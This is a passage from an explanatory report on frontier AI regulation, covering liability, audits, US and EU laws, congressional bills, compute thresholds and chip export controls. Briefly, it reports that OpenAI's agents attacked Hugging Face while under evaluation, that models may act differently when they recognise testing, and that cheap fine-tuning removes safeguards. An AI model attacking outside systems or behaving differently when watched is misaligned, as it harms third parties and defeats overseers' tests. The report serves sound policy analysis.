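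**Liability** lets lawmakers decide who will pay for a harm without knowing what the harm will be. How much courts need to know depends on the standard. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and there is little agreement yet on what that means for a frontier model. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal rules relied on liability for severe harms to help enforce its other duties. But the Institute for Security and Technology found that the proposal covered liability in a single principle and left the standard for others to work out.

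Outside auditors need criteria to judge a company by. If they check only whether the company kept its own promises, officials need to know very little about what AI can do, but the company is free to promise almost nothing. If auditors apply a government standard, officials need to know enough to write it.

Auditors are also scarce. OpenAI's plan relies on an industry of private assessors that barely exists, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, prefers a competitive market. In a press release on Capitol Releases, he argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can, provided they are accountable for real-world results. That accountability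 matters because a company that chooses and pays its own verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. For rare disasters, though, the bad results may take years to appear.

**If-then commitments** are duties triggered by a test result. For example, if a model can give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, then the developer must protect the model against theft and block such requests before releasing it. Regulators don't have to predict when a model will gain this ability, which is the hardest thing to predict, but they do have to know which abilities are dangerous, which tests reveal them and which safeguards are good enough.

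*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, lists several ways the tests can fail. An ability may appear only after release, when users connect the model to new tools or train it further. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Someone may steal a dangerous model while its developer is still deciding what to do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still being evaluated, so a duty that depended on the result would have come too late.

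**Pre-release approval** shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who may not release a model until an official or an approved assessor accepts that it is safe enough. The government doesn't have to predict a particular harm, but it has to define "safe enough" and employ people who can judge it. In the United States, much of this work would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that an approval requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Approval can let through a danger that the tests missed, or keep a useful model from people who need it. It also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

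The Centre for Future Generations would therefore have governments decide which systems are too risky to develop at all. Of these rules, this one requires the most foresight, because officials would have to judge a system before it exists.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends strong early rules with the maximin principle, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulating is slower progress and the worst result of not regulating is a catastrophe, maximin favours regulation even when nobody can quantify the risk. Tokson points out that governments already act on risks of this kind, such as pandemics and climate change.

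Maximin is hard to apply because someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology. Tokson applies it only to risks that are more than trivial, but that requires a rough judgment of probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can make reliably for AI. Slower progress can also lead to deaths if it delays a medical treatment. Maximin is a better argument for a short delay that officials can lift than for a permanent ban.

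### The laws already passed

The European Union and three US states have passed laws aimed at the most advanced models. Whether these laws cover a developer depends mostly on how much compute it uses to train its models.

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft |
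| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

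The state laws rely on the kinds of rule that need the least foresight. California requires a developer to write and publish its own method for preventing a catastrophe. If the method turns out to be poor, the developer can change it without waiting for the legislature. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find, but the Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice that is easier to revise than the law.

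These laws still contain guesses about what the harm will look like. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. Gradual damage, like that from car exhaust, falls outside the definition.

The EU has already had to correct its AI Act. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, six days before that deadline, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The change was difficult because the EU had fixed the date in the statute and had to pass another statute to move it. Companies that had prepared on time ended up worse off than those that had gambled on a delay, because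 they had paid for work they didn't yet need to do.

### The bills in Congress

Congress was slower, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026 its members were still far from agreement and President Trump still opposed regulation. But by early December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

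The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors wanted uniform national rules to replace differing state laws. Trahan's later version gives up that aim by leaving stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

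Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use matters because approval at release would not address an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The bill's sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19, according to Jacobs's office, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

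SAFE would also let CAISI require developers to set limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to frontier development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

By Parson's standard, SAFE is well designed, because it would let an agency tighten or loosen the rules without a new law each time. It would also give that agency a great deal of power over a major industry. Its timing is worse, because most of its measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill passed.

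A delay of that length could be useful if the government spent it hiring evaluators. But the emergency orders would remain the main federal power in the meantime, and the administration's experience in June 2026 shows how awkward emergency powers can be.

### Improvising in June 2026

Until then, the Trump administration had mostly tried to remove rules it considered a burden on AI companies, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The early-June order on voluntary testing was a compromise that gave the government up to 30 days with a model before release. An earlier draft, which the president declined to sign, allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

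The voluntary approach lasted less than two weeks. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The ban on foreign users may have led to a complete withdrawal because a company that serves millions of people online can't easily check everyone's nationality.

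The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed on June 26, with the government vetting the first users. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals.

The administration reportedly completed a testing framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only." According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release details about it in November. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. That is very little time, especially with so few qualified auditors available.

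Collingridge would have approved of some of this. The government acted quickly, and it reversed the Anthropic decision after 19 days, whereas the NIH took 30 months to relax rules it knew were too strict. Executive action can be much easier to undo than a statute.

But his test also requires that people can find out whether a decision was a mistake, and the administration did badly on this. If the criteria are secret, a developer can't show that it met them, and an outside expert can't show that they are wrong. Even before the withdrawal, a critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objected that the government was classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary system when most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. There may be good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since a published test can help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass.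 But those reasons don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a developer can appeal.

The rule separated users by nationality because it was an export control, which is meant to keep goods and technology from foreigners. That makes sense if the worry is a foreign government, but less sense if the worry is that the model could help any criminal attack a hospital's computers, because an American criminal could do that too.

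California's SB 53 had been in force for more than five months by then, but it did not give anyone the power to stop a release. The main weakness of relying only on rules that need little foresight is that they help a government learn about a danger without giving it a lawful way to respond. Even without knowing what Fable 5 could do, Congress could have settled in advance which agency may stop a release, for how long, on what kind of evidence and with what right of appeal.

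## Why regulate computing power rather than AI systems?

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for regulating AI through compute. Its main argument is that compute is much easier to govern than anything else a developer needs. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI at the time, and the group disagreed about which compute policies would be wise.

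### What makes compute easier to govern

Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and talented people. Sastry and colleagues rate each of these, along with the finished model, on four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
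| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, partly because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and at 40% of peak speed it would need nearly five months to perform 10²⁶ operations. An owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another kind of factory, and a satellite picture doesn't show what the chips are computing.

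Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep other people from using it by disconnecting them. Two people also can't use the same computing power at the same time. But anyone who downloads a paper describing an algorithm can copy the algorithm for almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Officials can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but they have no comparable way to measure researchers' talent. A government that tried to control whom researchers work with would also be interfering with basic liberties. Because so few companies make advanced chips, a government can affect the world's supply by regulating a handful of those companies.

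Most safety law governs the sale or use of a product. Sastry and colleagues expect any system of AI regulation to include rules on use, but they think such rules would miss the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on too few chips for anyone to notice, and thieves can run a stolen copy in a country that ignores the rules. A model can also do harm before its developer releases it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

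### Three uses of compute

Sastry and colleagues want governments to use computing power to see who is building advanced AI, to influence who can build it, and to enforce rules.

**Visibility** requires the least intervention. Cloud companies could report very large training jobs, and chip makers and resellers could record each transfer of an AI chip in a register, just as American businesses already have to report cash payments of more than $10,000. The main danger is that the reports would reveal a lot about how leading companies build their models, which would make the regulator's files attractive to spies. An official who left for a competitor could also take some of that knowledge with them.

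**Allocation** means changing who gets compute. A government could give more of it to researchers working on defences against AI misuse, or spread it more evenly among countries. Several governments could pool their chips in a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Export controls are also a form of allocation, because they withhold chips from some buyers. The authors call allocation "a blunt tool" because it depends on knowing in advance which people or projects are likely to do good or harm.

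**Enforcement** means denying access to compute as a penalty, or setting conditions on it. For example, a cloud company could require a safety audit before renting out a large cluster, and cut off a customer who broke the terms. The authors want regulators to set the conditions, because cloud companies profit from accepting customers. They also discuss chips that would enforce limits themselves, but call that idea highly speculative.

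Control over chips gives a government a way to punish developers who break a safety law, but lawmakers still have to write a good law.

### The thresholds in current law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, unless there is reason to think otherwise. To help decide which models are general-purpose, the European Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, images or video, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

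California's SB 53 applies to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), reinforcement learning and other major changes to the model (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

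The vetoed SB 1047 used the same compute figure but also required the training to have cost more than $100 million. It would have let a new state agency choose the figure from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10²⁶.

When Heim and Koessler wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the compute used in the biggest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the difference between the EU's and California's thresholds, in about 20 months. If OpenAI could devote all of its roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents to one training run, it would pass California's threshold in less than two days.

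Ansari points out that the EU's figure depends on three assumptions: that regulators can get reliable numbers, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so as the technology changes. Critics have disputed all three.

### A rough proxy for danger

The best-known criticism is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, thinks the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. No policy that used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ included a justification for that number. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether the number is right.

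Hooker shows that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against limiting compute than it seems, because a small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a large one. BLOOM was also far from the best model of its time, so the comparison shows that developers can waste compute, but not that they can reach the frontier without large amounts of it.

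A better objection is that models much too small to reach the laws' thresholds commonly produce toxic text and repeat private information from their training data. When Hooker wrote, no model in public use had reached the American threshold, so the order's extra scrutiny applied only to future models.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they think Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a compute threshold. They would use it as an "initial filter" to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then help decide which safeguards they need, and most other AI rules would apply regardless of compute. A filter has to work early and with little effort, and compute is one of the few things a developer can estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

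Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest training runs, because the leading language models have consistently been trained with the most compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits this pattern, since it beat GPT-4 with less compute but only about three years later, after other companies had built models with similar abilities. The argument would fail if a dangerous new ability first appeared in a modest training run. Specialised models are the most likely exception, and Sastry and colleagues accept that some of them could be dangerous with little compute.

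### Ability that training compute misses

Training compute does not measure the extra reasoning a model can do at run time, so two copies of the same model can differ greatly in ability depending on how much their users spend on running them.

The arrival of models built to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, changed expert advice on which computation to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A year later Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the European Commission's research service. It recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the deployed model's parameters, with specific exceptions. Heim and his co-authors said they would probably have given different advice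 a year earlier.

This wider definition includes reinforcement learning but leaves out the computation a model uses to answer users. Including that computation wouldn't solve the problem, because a popular chatbot that answers billions of easy questions would look more dangerous than a rarely used model working on one difficult attack.

Developers can also train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher." Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student could become nearly as capable as its teacher while its training stays below 10²⁵ FLOP. The preamble to the EU Act suggests counting the computation used to generate training data, but this may add very little. V4-Pro uses about 98 billion FLOP to produce a token, so generating a trillion tokens for a student would take about 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the computation used to pre-train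 V4-Pro.

In such cases, the Act also lets the EU classify models using benchmarks and other indicators. Regulators could identify a capable student model this way, but they would have to measure what it can do, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary at this stage.

### Who checks the figures?

Regulators have to rely on the figures that developers report, but they can at least check those figures for inconsistencies by calculating the total computation used in training in two ways. Erben and colleagues describe both methods. One uses the number of model parameters and training tokens, and the other uses the number of chips, how fast they ran and for how long.

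Suppose a developer reports using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, just below the EU threshold, but cloud records show that it used 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could have performed about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator would know to ask about the difference, which might have an honest explanation, such as failed runs or work on another model.

Undisclosed training runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Ansari warns that a developer could split a run among several cloud companies or countries so no single provider sees the total.

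Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them. It can also fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers give companies a reason to be honest, but the unit that would evaluate the models has only 36 staff, as Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

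False reports are probably a small problem while a threshold only triggers paperwork. The largest developers are so far above the threshold that they couldn't plausibly deny it, and only developers near it have much to gain from misreporting. A cap on compute, however, would give every developer that wanted a bigger model a reason to cheat.

### Raising, supplementing or replacing the thresholds

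Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly, to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. France and Germany also want a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and other experts support revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest their classification.

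The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

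The compute threshold could reasonably go up or down over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a government worried about one particular ability should lower the threshold. A government that mainly worries about unfamiliar abilities should raise it to keep up with the leading models. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both, and would also raise the threshold if experience showed that the models it covered were fairly safe.

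Regulators who raise the threshold to follow the frontier are assuming that last year's leading models become less worrying once newer ones overtake them. This is reasonable if regulators have studied the older models and people have had time to prepare, but less so if an older model can help someone make a biological weapon. That help is no less dangerous once a better model exists.

Other proposals would add a second measure. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch models whose failures would affect the most people. A study for the European Commission's research service proposes a broader measure of a model's "reach." CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that measuring reach could extend the rules to more companies and would require regulators to learn how to monitor effects such as bias and misinformation.

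Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measurements in an index of risk. The percentile would keep the rule from going out of date. But a developer planning a training run couldn't know whether its model would exceed the threshold, since that would depend on what competitors released. The rule would also always cover some models, even in a year when all of them were harmless.

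The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects on more basic grounds that a threshold based on compute alone departs from the AI Act's original approach. The Act was originally supposed to regulate systems according to how people use them, without favouring any technical design.

### Does this avoid the need to understand capabilities?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international system to pause AI development, makes the strongest claim for regulating compute. People can test only for dangers they have thought of, and advanced AI may fail in ways nobody can predict. A limit on compute would hold back a dangerous model whether or not anyone knew of the danger.

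That is an advantage over tests, but someone still has to choose the limit. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, but physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, while nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a model that could cause a catastrophe. That number also changes as algorithms improve. The pause proposal would let regulators revise its thresholds quickly, but to do that well they would have to keep learning what models can do.

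*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the options for setting a threshold relative to the current frontier. A threshold above the frontier allows models whose new abilities are hard to predict, while one at the frontier may allow models that are already dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious, but it may burden harmless work. Choosing among them requires judging how dangerous today's models are and how quickly that is changing.

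How accurate a compute threshold must be depends on what happens to developers who cross it. If they only have to register, a threshold that is too low means some extra paperwork for a few companies. Casper and colleagues therefore defend compute thresholds for registration, but they want careful cost-benefit analysis before a government uses one to restrict a model's release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

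Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, reached a similar conclusion. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he accepted a compute threshold as a temporary way to get four leading developers to talk to the federal government about their plans, but thought it would probably be ineffective for rules that impose real costs.

It is mostly true that governments can regulate compute without understanding AI if they only require reporting, but much less true if they set a cap. A cap set too low could prevent a useful medical model, and one set too high could give people false confidence. Heim and Koessler allow for a middle course, in which crossing a threshold triggers precautions that regulators can remove later if they prove unnecessary. This reduces the harm from a badly chosen threshold, provided that somebody studies the models and lifts the unnecessary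 precautions.

Rules about who may have compute require governments to judge buyers rather than AI systems. Governments have long experience of deciding which foreign buyers to trust with sensitive goods, and they can suspect that a company is buying for an army without understanding neural networks. But judging buyers is a poor way to predict accidents. Almost any scheme for allocating chips would have approved OpenAI, and its agents still attacked another company.

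Decisions about regulating computing power are also political. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that France's AI Commission criticised Biden's order for strengthening American dominance by slowing foreign AI development. A country that suspects this motive has less reason to cooperate, even if it shares the concern about safety.

A government needs to know the least about particular AI capabilities when its aim is to stay ahead of a rival. It only has to believe that AI will matter for military or economic power and that more compute gives a country more of that power, whichever abilities turn out to be most useful. This reasoning can justify withholding chips from the rival, but it gives no reason to think models built at home will be safe.

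## How do limits on exporting and buying AI chips work?

The US government limits China's supply of AI chips mainly to stay ahead of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security made some sales easier in January 2026, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still gave the aim as maintaining "the United States' technological superiority." The bureau has rewritten the chip rules at least five times since October 2022, usually because chip makers or Chinese buyers had found a way around the previous version.

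The procedure for exporters has stayed much the same. The exporter compares the chip's speed with a threshold in the regulations. If the chip exceeds it, the exporter checks whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use requires a licence and, if so, applies to BIS for one. BIS consults other departments, then approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions.

### What makes a chip controlled

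US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length corrects for this. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and twice as many 8-bit ones, so its TPP comes out the same either way:

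989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

A line based on TPP alone would let a company sell several small chips that together do the work of a large one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For data-centre chips, the rule has two tiers:

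| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strict | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Exporters could send lower-tier chips to China without a full licence if they notified BIS 25 days ahead and it did not object.

The H100 and the H20 each have about 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives them densities of about 19 and 2.9. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H20 falls outside both tiers, but it misses one lower-tier condition by only about 30 points of TPP and the other by only 0.3 of density.

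### Chips designed to fit under the line

Nvidia had done this before. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a similar measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

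Slower connections hinder large training runs, which spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less. BIS evidently decided that slower connections made too little difference, and in October 2023 it dropped connection speed from the test. The A800 and H800 then needed licences too, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

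This time Nvidia cut only the chip's computing speed. The H20 computes at about 15% of the H100's speed, but its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. To produce each token of an answer, a chip must read the model's active parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits how quickly a model can run. The H20 was therefore poor for training but quite good for inference. That made it more valuable once developers began building models that reason at length before answering.

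In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and it defined the affected chips by the speed of their memory and connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose such a requirement by letter, without publishing a rule. By August the government had allowed the sales, after Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from them.

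Officials could set the TPP threshold without knowing what any AI model could do, but they had to know which chip feature would matter most to developers. That feature changed within two years.

### Who needs a licence, and how BIS decides

The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, and US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in those places, wherever the chips were delivered, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having them sent to its subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS also began requiring licences for exports to more than 40 other countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, from which chips might be sent on to China.

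BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions it considers a threat. Exporters need a licence to sell them even ordinary American goods, wherever they are located. Military and weapons uses also require a licence. An exporter that ignores obvious warning signs about a buyer can be liable as if it had known the truth, and BIS publishes lists of these "red flags." It added eight in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

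BIS usually reviews applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse unless the exporter gives them an unusually good reason to approve. Under a presumption of approval, they need a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they can decide either way. A change of review policy can therefore open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled chips. H200 sales to China became possible this way in January 2026.

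### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, so many of them could reach customers without entering the United States. American export law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule gives the US jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip that exceeds the performance line if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or if the plant's essential equipment is a product of American technology.

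Nearly every advanced chip meets the production test, because the leading factories all use some American machines and most designers use American software. The US government can do little to physically stop a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, but TSMC depends too heavily on its American suppliers and customers to risk losing them. The rule would become less effective if someone built a complete supply chain without American technology, as China is trying to do.

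In January 2025 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to destinations worldwide, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains. BIS has since abandoned most of the regulations that accompanied this change but kept the rule's worldwide reach.

A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and order it from a foreign factory under a harmless description. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by shifting the burden of proof to the factory. BIS presumes that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. The factory can rebut this if, for instance, BIS has approved the designer, or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).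 The transistor count is a crude test, but a packaging company can check it without knowing what the customer plans to run.

### Limits on equipment and memory

A country that cannot buy advanced chips may try to make them, so the United States has restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips from the start. The October 2022 rules required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory. They also barred Americans from helping those factories without permission, which matters because the equipment needs constant maintenance. A year later, according to the National Law Review, BIS issued separate rules for chips, equipment and additions to the Entity List.

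American controls alone would have left a gap, since ASML is Dutch and several other important toolmakers are Japanese. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands also began requiring export licences for some less advanced tools, including the best of ASML's previous type of machine.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the equipment controls again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It also restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run at full speed. Two of the three companies that make this memory are South Korean, so the memory control also depends on the foreign direct product rule. Squire Patton Boggs notes that BIS created an exception for less advanced factories, under strict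 conditions, so that American companies could keep supplying the market for older kinds of chip.

Equipment controls act more slowly than chip controls because a factory can keep using its existing machines for years and may stock up before a new rule takes effect. But equipment controls restrict what China can produce for itself, which a limit on Nvidia's exports cannot do.

### Caps on whole countries

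Until 2025, the rules mostly concerned the type of chip and the buyer, and did not cap how many chips a friendly or neutral country could acquire. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have introduced such a cap (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, could buy with few restrictions. Countries under an arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country would get an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,800, the allocation was enough for about 50,000 of them:

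790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

Buyers who preferred newer chips would use up the allocation sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same allocation covered only about 22,000 B200s.

Several exceptions loosened the cap:

- **Small orders.** A company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up its country's allocation.
- **Government agreements.** A country that made suitable security commitments to the United States could double its cap to about 100,000 H100s.
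- **Universal validated end users.** A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries. It could keep no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and no more than 25% outside the group altogether. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
- **National validated end users.** A trusted company from a capped country could build up to about 320,000 H100s' worth in one country by the end of 2027.

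The percentages would have kept most of the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries even as the total grew. The fixed cap would not have grown with it. Fifty thousand H100s in one place, running at 40% of their peak speed, need about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which California's law applies. In January 2025 a capped country could in principle have trained a model as large as almost any in existence, but by 2027 the same allocation would have looked small.

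The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew it could not forecast very far ahead. In questions and answers published with a table of each country's allocation, BIS (2025) said it offered a three-year plan so that businesses could make decisions, but declined to set figures for later years because security needs and the AI industry were changing.

The rule would also have required a licence to export the parameters of closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt.

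Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the changes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Nvidia and several governments strongly opposed them. The capped countries included US partners such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Nobody ever had to comply with a country cap, so there is no evidence of how well one would have worked.

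### A cap on sales to China

The Trump administration took a different approach to quantity. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This chip computes about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and the memory is faster.

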